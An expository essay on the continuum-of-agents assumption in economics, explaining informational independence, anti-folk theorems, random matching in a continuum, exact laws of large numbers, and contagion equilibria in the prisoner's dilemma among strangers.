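# The continuum-of-agents assumption in economics: why one person's actions do not affect what others observe

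## What economists assume when they assume a continuum of agents

A continuum of agents is a population with as many members as there are points on a line. Economists label each person with a number between 0 and 1 and measure a group by the length of line it covers, so everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 makes up a quarter of the population and any one person makes up none of it. No real population is like this, but economists use it to approximate a large one in models of search markets, industrialisation, traffic and much else. It simplifies the mathematics and captures the idea that one person has a negligible effect on a large enough population.

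People in a continuum model usually have no reason to build a reputation, fear retaliation or try to teach anyone a lesson, because nothing one person does changes what the others will see. This depends on a separate assumption about what people can observe, since it does not follow from each person having zero weight. That assumption is often the doubtful one when economists apply a continuum model to a real crowd.

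### Aumann's market

Economists had long described perfect competition as a state in which each trader's influence is negligible, and had then written down models with finitely many traders, each of whom has some influence. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, set out to remove the mismatch. His traders are the points of the interval [0, 1]. Trader t arrives with a bundle of goods i(t) and goes home with a bundle x(t), and the trades are feasible if the totals match:

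∫ x(t) dt = ∫ i(t) dt

These totals are integrals, or areas under a curve, and moving a single point of the curve does not change the area. In a market of N traders, by contrast, the total per trader changes by d/N when one trader receives d more units. With a million traders, the change is a millionth of d, which is tiny but not zero.

Aumann's main theorem concerns the core, the set of allocations from which no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. With a continuum of traders, the core consists of exactly the outcomes that competitive prices produce, whereas with finitely many traders it usually contains other outcomes as well.

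The agents need not form an interval, since any measure space without atoms would do. An atom is, roughly, a single trader with positive size. HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* illustrates an atom with a Mr Atom, who occupies the interval from 1/4 to 1/2 while each other trader occupies a single point. Aumann's own example was General Motors, and he said that his results do not apply where such traders matter.

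Aumann admits that a shopping centre does not look much like a fluid, but he argues that an economic policymaker in Washington works with figures summed over regions and industries, so the single consumer is as anonymous to the policymaker as a molecule is to a physicist. This adds a claim about what someone observes to the claim about size. The added claim matters little in Aumann's market, where people trade once and nobody can respond later, but if the same people come back tomorrow, the argument depends almost entirely on it.

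### Three claims that travel together

Economists who write "there is a continuum of agents" now usually mean three things by it.

One assumption is that random differences between individuals cancel out. If everyone tosses a fair coin, exactly half the population gets heads. Sun and Zhang (2008) show in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty* that luck cancels out in every group of positive size if and only if each person's luck is independent of almost everyone else's.

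Another assumption is that one person cannot change the aggregate. This is Aumann's point about integrals, and it holds whether or not individual luck averages out. If a drought may hit every farm in a country at once, for example, the national harvest is uncertain, but no single farmer can change it.

The last assumption is that one person's action does not change the probability distribution of what others observe, now or later. I will call this informational independence. Economists often assume it without saying so. Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, point out that in a finite population one observed deviation may set off a chain of punishment, which a continuum model rules out by assumption.

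Informational independence does not require a continuum. Dubey and Kaneko (1983), in *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, give an example with a thousand players. Five hundred of them each pick a number between 0 and 1, and the other five hundred then see only which band of ten the total falls in. If the total is 145, each person's pick counts toward it but can change it by at most 1, so no one acting alone can change the band that the second group sees, which is 140 to 150. If the total were 149.8, anyone who had picked 0.8 or less could have moved it into the next band. Game theorists call such a person pivotal.

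### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest place to see what informational independence does to behaviour. Two people choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the notation of Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, the payoffs to each player are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
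| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Defecting gives a player g more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and l more if the other defects. Both g and l are positive, and g is smaller than l + 1, so mutual cooperation gives the pair the largest total. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only her own strategy. If the two people play once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

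Now let them play every period without end, which makes it a repeated game. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on next period's payoff relative to today's; it lies between 0 and 1, and a patient player has δ near 1. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating brings 1 in every period, worth 1/(1 − δ) altogether. Defecting brings 1 + g today and nothing afterwards. So cooperation is an equilibrium if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

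δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1, a δ of one half is enough. The folk theorem generalises the idea, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in equilibrium. Both results depend on the other player seeing the defection and responding to it.

### Why the future drops out

Put one player, Anna, into a population where informational independence holds. Let a be her action today and u(a) her expected payoff today. Write ω for everything that others observe from now on, and V(ω) for the most she can earn from tomorrow onwards, given how they respond to it. She chooses a to maximise

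u(a) + δ E[V(ω) | a].

Informational independence means that ω has the same distribution for every a. The expected value of V(ω) is therefore a constant, K, and the agent maximises u(a) + δK. Since δK is the same for every action, she picks the action with the highest payoff today, which economists call myopic play. In the prisoner's dilemma she defects, whether δ is 0.1 or 0.999.

The argument requires that Anna's choice today affect her future only through other people. If she can save what she earns, or if trying an action teaches her something she would not otherwise learn, her choice affects her future directly and K is no longer constant. The plain repeated prisoner's dilemma has neither feature. Her current partner does see what she did to him, but the proof still holds as long as this never affects how anyone treats her later.

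Kaneko (1981), in *Some Remarks on the Folk Theorem in Game Theory*, argued that limited observation in a continuum removes the folk theorem's huge variety of equilibria. Dubey and Kaneko then proved their anti-folk theorem, which says that when players discount the future, a sequence of outcomes is an equilibrium of the repeated game exactly when each outcome in it is an equilibrium of the game played once. They compare a game in which everyone sees the whole history of aggregate play with one in which everyone sees nothing. If Anna deviates in the first game, the others see and do the same things they would have if she hadn't. A deviation that benefits her in the second game would therefore benefit her in the first too, so the two games have the same equilibrium outcomes, and seeing past aggregate play doesn't help players deter deviations.

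This result depends on players discounting future payoffs. If they cared only about their long-run average payoff, Anna would lose nothing by playing foolishly for a thousand periods, because no finite number of periods changes that average. Massó and Rosenthal (1989), in *More on the "anti-folk" theorem*, note that Kaneko's result takes a different form under that criterion, and they need extra topological assumptions to obtain a parallel result.

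### What people must not see

Suppose an announcer watches a continuum of players, all cooperating, and names anyone who defects alone. Once someone is named, everybody defects forever. Anna has zero weight, so the share of the population that cooperates is 100 per cent whether or not she does. But if she defects, she gets 1 + g today and nothing after that, whereas cooperating gives her 1 in every period, so she cooperates whenever δ ≥ g/(1 + g). This is the same condition as in the two-player game. Her zero weight does not weaken her incentives, because the others respond to her name rather than to her effect on the average.

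So economists need a restriction on what people see as well as a population without atoms. Dubey and Kaneko include one in their definition of a nonatomic game, which requires that no player can detect a change in the moves of a measure-zero set of players. They regard this condition as essential and most of their others as fairly innocuous. They say the theorem fails without it, and mention a "dilemma game with rumour" as a source of counterexamples.

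In practice, modellers impose the restriction in one of two ways. Either people see only aggregates, such as a price or the fraction who cooperated, or each person sees only what happens in her own meetings, with partners she can't recognise. Dubey and Kaneko's theorem covers the first case but not quite the second. It assumes that nobody detects a single person's move or, in a weaker version, that a few people may detect it but nobody's payoff depends on what any single other person does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's partner detects her move and his payoff depends on it, so neither version holds, and strangers who meet in pairs need a separate argument.

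How reasonable the restriction is depends far more on the setting than on the number of agents. The announcer is more realistic than he sounds. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. The federation monitors each member's sales and can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched and the syrup impounded, so no member can count on going unnoticed.

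### A shock that hits everyone

When there are common shocks, one person's action can be strongly correlated with what others observe without affecting it. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be in a boom or a slump, and people get some indication of which it is before they act. In a boom 90 per cent of them invest, in a slump 10 per cent, and a statistics office publishes the share. For somebody who learns that Anna invested, the probability that the published figure will be 90 per cent is nine in ten. If he learns that she did not invest, it is one in ten. But the office would have published the same figure if she had done the opposite.

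Informational independence holds only conditional on the shock. The figure is 90 per cent in a boom and 10 per cent in a slump, whatever Anna does. The proof of myopic play needs one change, because K now takes one value in a boom and another in a slump. Anna weights the two values by the probabilities she gives to a boom and a slump before she acts. Since her action changes neither the state of the economy nor her evidence about it, the weighted average is again a constant. When researchers take such a model to data, a correlation between one person's conduct and what others later see is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the person had any influence.

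### Large populations and the order of limits

Real populations are finite, so it matters how one gets from them to the continuum. Take N people whom chance pairs afresh every period, and for the moment let them recognise one another. Each cooperates with a given partner until one of the two defects, and from then on that pair defect against each other whenever they meet. If Anna defects on Bob she gains g today and loses 1 at every later meeting with him. They meet in any given period with probability 1/(N − 1), so the discounted loss she expects is δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)), and she cooperates if

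g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

With g = 1, this works in a population of up to 100 people when δ = 0.99 and up to 1,000 when δ = 0.999.

If N is fixed and δ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without bound, so cooperation is possible, as the folk theorem suggests. If δ is fixed and N grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, as in the continuum. The order of limits therefore matters, and whether a large population of patient people can cooperate depends on how large the population is relative to how patient the people are. Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that earlier research on repeated games established results in one limit or the other but did not study how N and δ must be related for cooperation to be possible. In random matching, the relevant quantity is (1 − δ)N, which is roughly the time a pair waits between meetings, scaled by the players' impatience.

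Even with δ fixed, a growing population need not behave like the continuum. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, treat it as a paradox that equilibria with finitely many agents can differ radically from those with a continuum. They show that the paradox disappears if people observe one another's actions with noise and the total noise does not fade too quickly as the population grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the reason with a public light that turns red if anyone defects. With perfect observation, each person is pivotal when the others cooperate, and cooperation requires the same patience from ten people as from ten million. But if each person defects by accident 1 per cent of the time, the chance that none of the other 999 people in a group of 1,000 does so in a given period is about one in 23,000. The light is then red in practically every period whatever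 Anna does, so she may as well defect.

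## Why strangers matched at random learn nothing of one another's past

Dubey and Kaneko's theorem does not cover strangers who meet in pairs, so they need a separate argument. Suppose everyone in a population is paired at random again each round, and Anna defects on Bob today. Bob knows, but Anna loses something later only if someone she meets in a later round treats her differently because of what she did to him. Without public records or announcements, news of the defection can spread only through meetings, so we can count how many people it could have reached.

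### How many people one action can reach

After today's round, Anna's choice can have affected only her own experience and Bob's. Tomorrow Anna meets Carla and Bob meets David. Bob may be harsher with David because of what Anna did, and Anna may act differently towards Carla because she went unpunished, so the group of people her choice may have affected grows to four. Each member has one partner per round and can add at most one person. After t rounds, counting today's, the group has at most 2^t members. It has fewer if two members meet each other, since neither then adds anyone new.

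Given the same run of luck, everybody outside the group has lived through exactly what they would have lived through if Anna had cooperated. If her next partner comes from outside, he will do what he would have done anyway. In a population of N, that partner is equally likely to be any of the N − 1 other people, and at most 2^t − 1 of them belong to the group. The probability that he belongs to it is therefore at most

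(2^t − 1)/(N − 1).

For a population of a million, the numbers look like this:

| Rounds, t | Largest possible group, 2^t | Upper bound on the probability | Share of the population reached (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | none | 65% |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | none | 98.5% |

The approximate shares account for members of the group meeting each other. Someone outside the group stays outside after a round only if her partner is outside too, so the share of people outside is squared every round. If the group starts with one person in N, its share of the population after t rounds is about 1 − e^(−2^t/N).

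The formula gives no useful bound at round 20 because by then about two people in three have a chain of meetings that leads back to Anna. Doubling the population keeps the bound useful for only one more round. Even with eight billion people, it stops being useful at round 33.

A chain of meetings makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Bob treats David as he would have treated him anyway, David is unaffected. Whether people would pass a grievance on, and whether that prospect would deter Anna, depends on their strategies. But the rounds in which it could happen may matter a great deal to her, depending on her discount factor, δ. At δ = 0.5, the rounds after the twentieth carry about a millionth of the total weight Anna puts on her payoffs. At 0.9 they carry 12 per cent, and at 0.99 they carry 82 per cent. For any fixed δ, a large enough population delays the rounds in which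 influence is possible until they carry almost no weight, but that population may have to be extremely large. With δ = 0.9, the rounds in which the bound is no longer informative carry more than 1 per cent of the weight until N reaches about fourteen trillion.

Economists usually assume that people cannot recognise one another, and call this set-up anonymous random matching. Anonymity would stop the affected people from singling Anna out, but it does not change the bound on their number. The bound does depend on how people meet. If everyone met ten people at once in each round, the affected group could grow elevenfold every round and exceed a million in six. If Anna only ever met people from her own town of 1,000, N would be 1,000, and after ten rounds the bound would no longer exclude anyone in the town.

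In a continuum, the group that Anna's action could have reached after t rounds still has at most 2^t members, and a finite set of points has length zero. An endless list of points also has length zero, so the same is true of everyone her action could reach over all future rounds. The probability that she later meets any of them is therefore zero, and the behaviour of her future partners has the same distribution whatever she does to Bob. This property, called informational independence, is why she defects at any δ below 1.

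### Acquaintances in common

The claim that strangers know nothing of one another's past often means, more strongly, that when two people meet, no third person has had direct or indirect dealings with both. Karavaev (2009), in *A Theory of Continuum Economies with Independent Shocks and Matchings*, calls such a matching strongly anonymous and illustrates it with eight people. Agent 1 meets Agent 5, then Agent 3, then Agent 2. Because Agent 3 has already met Agent 7, Agent 1 has had direct or indirect dealings with Agents 3, 5 and 7 before the third meeting, while Agent 2 has had them with Agents 4, 6 and 8. These two groups include all eight people, so a fourth round of this kind is impossible. In a population of N, at most log₂ N such rounds are possible, even if someone plans every meeting.

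Random matching keeps people's histories apart less well than a matchmaker could. After ten rounds in a population of a million, the probability that Anna's treatment of Bob has reached her next partner is about 0.1 per cent, but the probability that she and this partner have some direct or indirect contact in common is about 30 per cent. The second figure comes from tracing both people's contacts backwards from their meeting. Each circle of contacts doubles with every earlier round, reaching about 512 people by round one, and the circles join if someone in one met someone in the other. The expected number of such meetings is 512 × 512 / 1,000,000, or about 0.26, in round one and about 0.35 over all ten rounds, which makes the probability of at least one about 30 per cent.

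When Anna and her partner have a contact in common, her experience is evidence about his, although the contact gives her no influence over him. If she has met many defectors lately, he is slightly more likely to have met some too. A model that treats each partner as an independent draw from the population assumes away this correlation.

Karavaev proves that two partners' histories can be independent only if strong anonymity holds, apart from cases with probability zero. Suppose each person randomly receives a private number from a continuous range, and partners tell each other everything they know. If Anna and her partner had a contact in common, both would have heard that contact's number. But if their histories are independent, the probability that both have heard the same number is zero.

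Having no common contacts does not guarantee that partners know nothing about each other. Karavaev gives the example of a single round in which the people with the highest numbers meet each other. They have no common contacts, but any of them who knows the rule can guess that her partner's number is high. The doubling argument also needs partners to be chosen at random, without regard to the past. If a matchmaker tends to pair people who have always cooperated with each other, Anna's defection changes whom she meets next, regardless of how many people it affects.

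### Why the average of a continuum of coin tosses is undefined

It is not obvious that a continuum of people can be paired at random in the required way. The same difficulty appears in the simpler case of coin tosses. Suppose each person is a point between 0 and 1 and tosses their own fair coin. Exactly half the population gets heads only if the set of people with heads has length one half.

The standard theory, due to Lebesgue, gives a length only to sets that collections of intervals can approximate, which mathematicians call measurable. A measurable set of length one half must fill more than 99 per cent of some short interval and less than 1 per cent of another. But if people toss independent coins, half of those in every interval should get heads. Uhlig's *A law of large numbers for large economies* (1996) proves the general result that if the average over every interval equals the mean,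 almost everyone must have drawn exactly the mean. This is impossible for coin tosses, because if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the mean is one half and nobody can draw it.

Economists had mostly ignored the problem until Judd (1985) pointed it out in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*. He showed that in the usual probability model for a continuum of independent coin tosses, the event "the set of heads is measurable" has no probability. A modeller can enlarge the model so that this event has a probability and half the population gets heads for sure. But this proves little, because other enlargements give other answers. Duffie and Sun (2011) note in *The Exact Law of Large Numbers for Independent Random Matching* that the pattern of outcomes can be made to equal any chosen pattern with probability one while the draws remain independent, so a modeller could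 equally well make 90 per cent of fair coins land heads.

Hammond (2023), in *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, argues that the pattern is almost surely not measurable, a stronger claim than Judd's. It seems too strong, since the enlargements that Duffie and Sun mention include independent draws with a measurable pattern. The proof probably has a gap, because it compares the random pattern with a step function fixed beforehand, whereas the definition of an integral allows a different step function for each pattern. Judd's weaker result is enough to cause the trouble, because it leaves the share of heads unsettled.

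Random pairing leads to a contradiction, which Karavaev takes from McLennan and Sonnenschein. Economists want the share of any group that meets a second group to equal the second group's share of the population. If the first group is any half of the population and the second group is the people they meet, the second group is also half. Half of the first group should then meet someone in the second, but all of them do.

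This contradiction disappears if the modeller must name the groups before the random matching. For any two groups named beforehand, the proportions can equal their expected values with probability one, but they cannot do so for every group someone might pick after seeing who met whom.

### Sun's Fubini extension and the exact law of large numbers

People's outcomes can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each way everybody's luck could fall. The average along a row is one person's expected outcome, and the average down a column is the population average if luck falls that way. Under Fubini's theorem, averaging along the rows and then over people gives the same result as averaging down the columns and then over luck. The theorem does not apply to a table of independent draws, because such a table is not measurable in the usual sense.

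A short proof shows that the table of independent draws is not measurable in the usual sense. Hammond and Sun show in *Joint Measurability and the One-way Fubini Property* that almost every row of any table that is measurable in this sense is independent of the corresponding row in the table of independent draws. If the table of independent draws were itself measurable, almost every row would be independent of itself. The probability p of heads would then satisfy p = p × p, which is true only if p is 0 or 1.

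Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, deals with this by admitting more tables. A Fubini extension is a larger collection of measurable tables, for which both orders of averaging still exist and still agree. If the independent draws belong to this collection, a law of large numbers follows in a few lines. Let X(i) be person i's outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², and let M be the population average, ∫ X(i) di. Averaging in either order gives E[M] = μ. Applying the same property twice gives

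E[M²] = ∫∫ E[X(i)X(j)] di dj = μ²,

because X(i) and X(j) are independent for almost every pair, so E[X(i)X(j)] = μ². The variance of M is E[M²] − μ², which is zero, and M equals μ with probability one.

With N people, the same calculation runs over N² pairs, and N of these pair a person with himself. Those pairs leave a variance of σ²/N. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the share of heads is 0.05 percentage points. In a continuum, the pairs (i, i) form the diagonal of a square. The diagonal has no area, so these pairs add nothing to the variance. Economists call this an exact law of large numbers because the population average equals the mean with no margin of error.

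Sun's law requires only that each person's outcome be independent of almost everyone else's, the same condition as in Sun and Zhang's result. Duffie and Sun call this essential pairwise independence and point out that it allows a person's outcome to depend on those of a few others. A continuum of households of four would satisfy it even if the members of each household always won or lost together. Random matching requires such dependence, because if Anna's partner is Bob, then Bob's partner has to be Anna.

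The ordinary unit interval has too few measurable groups to serve as the population. Duffie and Sun use an extension that keeps the labels between 0 and 1 and the size of every group that already had one, but gives sizes to more groups. The framework has spread to mean field games, in which each of many small players responds to the distribution of all the others. *A Mean Field Game of Sequential Testing* (2024) uses a version of the exact law that is conditional on the shocks people have in common.

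### Random matching in a continuum

Pairing people at random requires more than the coin tosses that determine each person's luck. Duffie and Sun (2007), in *Existence of Independent Random Matching*, proved that a suitable random pairing exists. In their construction, the probability that Anna's partner comes from a given group equals that group's share of the population, so her chance of meeting any particular person is zero. For any two groups chosen before the matching, the share of the population that belongs to the first and meets the second is the product of the two groups' shares. If people come in a finite number of types, the type of Anna's partner is independent of the type of almost any other person's partner.

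The proof uses nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. It starts from a population whose size is an infinitely large whole number, which can be treated much like a finite one. Anna's and Bob's matches are not independent, because if he is her partner, she must be his. In a population this large, that dependence is infinitely small, and rounding off removes it.

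The 2011 paper shows that if a fraction p_k of people are of type k, then exactly p_k × p_l of the population are type-k people who meet someone of type l. Suppose 30 per cent of people have something to sell and 70 per cent want to buy it. Then 21 per cent of the population are sellers who trade, 21 per cent are buyers who trade, and 58 per cent do not trade. The mathematician G. H. Hardy used this rule for mating in a large population in 1908, and economists had been using it since the 1970s.

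They also follow people through many rounds. In each round, a person's type may change at random, she may meet someone, and the meeting may change her type again. The key assumption is that what happens to her at each step depends only on her current situation and is independent of what happens to almost everyone else. They prove that the share of each type in the population then follows a fixed path with probability one, and that the histories of almost any two people are independent.

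Call people touched if an initial group of defectors could have affected their experience, and let x be the share of touched people. An untouched person becomes touched if she meets a touched one, so the share next round is x + (1 − x)x, or x(2 − x). If 1 per cent of the population defects at the start, the share is 1.99 per cent after one round and practically 100 per cent after ten. If only Anna defects in a continuum, x starts at zero and stays there. In a population of a million, it starts at one millionth and passes 98 per cent by round 22. The continuum therefore describes the effect of one person's defection well in the early rounds and very badly later, because it sets the starting share to zero, and the share grows from any positive start, however small.

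A modeller can apply Duffie and Sun's theorems to repeated play by letting a person's type be her whole history. The theorems cover any finite number of types, and ten rounds with two possible actions allow at most 4^10, or about a million, histories of what the two partners did. But the main conclusions are stated for almost every person, so they may fail for a set of people of size zero, and Anna alone is such a set. To work out what happens when Anna deviates, the modeller still has to count the people she could have affected and assume that chance picks her partners without regard to the past, as it does almost everyone else's.

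Later work has widened the range of models. *Independent Random Matching* (Podczeck and Puzzello, 2010) allows infinitely many types, which helps with models in which people can hold any amount of money. *Dynamic Directed Random Matching* (Duffie, Qiao and Sun, 2015) covers searches that people direct at particular kinds of partner, as in many models of labour and financial markets. Economists also often let meetings happen at any moment instead of in rounds, and *Continuous Time Random Matching* (Duffie, Qiao and Sun, 2025) gave this practice its first rigorous foundation.

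### Other ways to make sense of it

Hammond would rather keep the ordinary interval. He proposes drawing people from the continuum at random, one after another, and averaging their outcomes. By the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of the first n approaches the mean as n grows, and he defines this limit as the integral. He calls it a Monte Carlo integral, after the method of estimating an area by sampling random points. Economists can calculate it just by integrating everyone's expected outcome, so the usual rules of calculus still apply. Hammond warns that a richer space of agents may invalidate some of macroeconomists' claims about the plain interval.

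The Monte Carlo integral reasonably defines an average as what a pollster would find by sampling the population. It doesn't assign a size to the set of people who got heads. It also doesn't provide a rule for pairing people, so it cannot replace Duffie and Sun's construction in a matching model.

The work with Sun similarly averages over luck first and people second, and does not require the reverse order to make sense. Requiring even this one order rules out the arbitrary enlargements, which would let a modeller assign the set of heads any size between 0 and 1.

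Uhlig's method needs no new spaces either. He cuts the interval into slices, takes one person from each, and adds up their outcomes, weighting each by the width of its slice. The variance of this sum is at most σ² times the width of the widest slice, so it shrinks to zero as the slices get thinner. The population average is defined as the limit of these sums, which implies nothing about the pattern of individual outcomes in any one realization of the random outcomes.

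Another option is to weaken the rules of probability. Standard theory requires the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to add up to the probability that one of them happens. *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics* proves that the law economists want holds if this is required only for finite lists. This is a serious drawback, because much of the standard theory of integration relies on the stronger rule.

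Karavaev changes what people know instead. In the usual model, six agents each throw a die, and the average varies from throw to throw. In Karavaev's, one die has 1 on every face, another has 2, and so on up to 6, and each agent receives one of the six without knowing which. Each agent faces the same risk as in the usual model, but the average is always 3.5. He extends the idea to a continuum in which all shocks and meetings follow a fixed plan that everyone knows, and people are unsure only of their own place in it. This lets him construct meetings that are strongly anonymous and independent of everyone's history. The approach suits models in which people in the same situation behave alike, since no one in them needs to know her own label.

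Some economists have written down explicit pairings. Alós-Ferrer pairs a continuum by randomly rotating a circle, which gives the right proportions for any finite set of types. But a single rotation determines everyone's partner, so the partners are not independent of one another. Duffie and Sun quote his warning that his paper does not justify informal uses of the law of large numbers. Boylan, and Gilboa and Matsui, pair populations with as many members as there are whole numbers.

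### Are these results only technical repairs?

For averages of individual luck, the theorems seem to have changed few answers, if any. Hardy's proportions were already right in 1908. The economist Truman Bewley, who knew of Judd's problem, avoided it in 1986 by defining aggregate consumption as the average of everyone's expected consumption, and the richer spaces of agents give the same number. The theorems are useful because they show that the assumptions are consistent with one another, unlike the naive versions, but they do not make the model any more or less realistic.

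The objection is weaker for matching, where the work on foundations revealed an assumption that modellers easily overlook. If a continuum of people is paired at random once and everyone keeps the same partner forever, each person's partner in every round is equally likely to come from any two groups of the same size. People with one permanent trait are also matched with people who have another in proportion to the second group's share of the population. Yet Anna is now in a two-person repeated game with Bob, and if she is patient enough she has reason to cooperate. The proportions in each round therefore do not determine whether partners will meet again, which has to be assumed separately. *On the observational equivalence of random matching* (Molzon and Puzzello, 2010) shows that many matching processes satisfy the same proportionality laws, and gives conditions on payoffs under which the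 choice between them does not matter, though it does matter in a repeated game with lasting partners.

### What the theorems leave open about finite populations

Duffie and Sun prove all their theorems for a continuum, so a claim about a finite population, even one of a million people, needs its own proof. They say that partners in a finite population are not independent, and that the correlation falls to zero only in the continuum. They also say that following finite populations through every round is intractable at best.

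One kind of proof, in Bélanger and Giroux's *Information Percolation* (2012), takes a sequence of ever larger finite populations. It shows that, by any fixed time t, the probability that a given member has interacted with any other more than once, directly or indirectly, becomes very small as the population grows. The time t must be fixed before the population grows, because if N is fixed instead, the touched share in Anna's population goes to 100 per cent as t increases.

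Another kind of result concerns equilibrium. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves that if players in a finite population copy an equilibrium of the continuum model, then for large enough N none of them can gain more than a small amount by acting differently. Here the discount factor must be fixed before N is chosen. The result shows that continuum equilibria are approximate equilibria in large populations, but it leaves open whether large populations have other equilibria that the continuum lacks.

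Uhlig gives an example in which one person's actions affect what others observe in a finite group but not in a continuum. A group of people with uncertain, private incomes want to insure one another, and everyone can see the group's average income. They agree that each will announce an income and then pay or receive the difference between it and the average. If the announced incomes do not average out to the known figure, everybody pays a large penalty, and the money is thrown away. Any single lie shifts the announced average and triggers the penalty, so each person does best to tell the truth if the others do, whether there are ten of them or ten million. In a continuum, one lie does not change the average, so the penalty no longer deters lying and the contract fails.

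As the finite groups grow, their average income converges to that of the continuum, by the law of large numbers, but their behaviour does not converge. The finite contract works only because people can compare the two averages exactly. If a statistics office published average income to the nearest pound, most single lies among ten million people would go unnoticed, and the finite group would be much like the continuum.

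## The prisoner's dilemma among strangers

In a continuum of strangers who know nothing about their partners, universal defection is the only equilibrium at any δ below 1, because what Anna does today cannot affect anyone she meets later. In any finite population, strangers can cooperate if they are patient enough. Michihiro Kandori proved this in 1992 under a condition on the payoffs, and Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that much of this condition was unnecessary. Both used contagion strategies, in which a person cooperates until she meets a defection and then defects against everyone. If Anna defects against Bob, he cannot single her out later because he would not recognise her. He defects against everyone he meets afterwards, and they do the same, until the defection reaches Anna.

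### How fast cooperation collapses

Suppose everybody in a population of N people follows a contagion strategy and Anna defects on Bob. From then on both defect, and defection spreads as fast as the effects of one action can, so the share of people who still cooperate squares each round. Cooperation collapses in about log₂ N rounds.

To see whether this deters Anna, treat the collapse as sudden. Suppose that she meets only cooperators for T = log₂ N rounds and only defectors afterwards. If she defects from now on, she earns 1 + g in each of the first T rounds and nothing after that, which is worth (1 + g)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). Cooperating for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). She therefore cooperates if (1 + g)(1 − δ^T) ≤ 1, or

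δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g).

With T = 1 this is the condition for two people who play each other repeatedly. Each doubling of the population delays the punishment by only one round. The table gives the δ that people need when g = 1. The last column is for people who recognise one another and punish only those who have defected on them personally.

| Population | Rounds to collapse | δ needed with contagion | δ needed with personal punishment |
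|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 20 | 0.97 | 0.999999 |
| 8 billion | 33 | 0.98 | 0.9999999999 |

At δ = 0.99, where personal punishment stops working at 100 people, contagion would deter Anna in a population of more than 10²⁰.

The assumption of a sudden collapse barely changes the result. If the cooperating share follows the squaring rule, a defector in a population of a million meets about 19.6 cooperators in the rest of her life, compared with 19.9 under the sudden-collapse assumption. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, do the calculation exactly by tracking the probability of every possible number of defectors from one round to the next. They note that a defector can meet only finitely many cooperators, even if the game goes on for ever, because each one stops cooperating after meeting her. Cooperating is therefore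 always better in a finite population if people are patient enough. With g = 1 and a million people, Anna can never collect more than about 40 by defecting, while the value of cooperating, 1/(1 − δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

Whether a finite population resembles the continuum depends on (1 − δ) log N under contagion and on (1 − δ)N under personal punishment.

No other strategy can do much better than contagion. After t rounds, at most 2^t people can have felt the effects of an action. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) uses this fact to show that defection is the only equilibrium once log N is large enough relative to 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 with g = l = 1, the argument rules out any cooperation in populations above about eleven billion. Contagion stops sustaining cooperation at a little over a hundred people. Between these two sizes, universal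 cooperation is impossible because no other response to a defection reduces cooperation faster than contagion does, but the argument doesn't exclude partial cooperation.

### Why Bob would punish a stranger

The calculation so far assumes that Bob carries out his part, which he may not want to do. When he meets David in the next round, Bob knows that cooperation is about to collapse, and that he can slow the collapse by cooperating with David.

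In a population of a million very patient people, Anna's defection leaves two defectors, Anna and Bob. In the next round Anna almost certainly meets a cooperator and turns him into a defector. If Bob defects on David, there will then be four defectors, and if he cooperates there will be three. Starting from three instead of four delays the collapse of cooperation by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 rounds, so Bob can expect to meet 0.4 more cooperators and earn 1 + g from each. By cooperating with David, he gives up g today. If g = 1, Bob gains about 0.8 by cooperating and loses 1, so he defects. If g = 0.5, he gains about 0.6 and loses 0.5, so he cooperates. Other people in Bob's position would do the same, so defection would not spread and Anna would have no punishment to fear. In a large population of very patient people, the threat to punish is credible only if g is at least about 0.7.

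Kandori deals with this by assuming that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large. Bob might meet Anna or her latest victim, and if l is large enough, he will not risk cooperating. But in a population of a million, the chance of meeting one particular defector is one in a million. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, l would have to exceed 100,000, when mutual cooperation gives each player 1. Camera and Gioffré show that l ≥ N − 2 is always enough, whatever δ is and however many defectors Bob thinks there are, but this bound is very large when N is large.

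Ellison instead let punishments end. Suppose everyone sees a random draw at the start of each round, and with a small probability the result is a signal for them all to forget the past and cooperate again. Camera and Gioffré separate two effects of this draw. It weakens the threat to Anna, because a punishment that may end soon is milder. But it also weakens Bob's reason to spare David, because the benefit of sparing him comes about twenty rounds later, when the collapse is nearly complete, and the punishment may be over by then.

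The solution is to make the punishment only just severe enough to deter Anna. With a million people, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.999, this means a 5 per cent chance of a fresh start each round, so a punishment lasts 19 rounds on average. Slowing the collapse then gains Bob only about 0.2, well below the 0.5 he gives up by not punishing, so he punishes even if l is not large.

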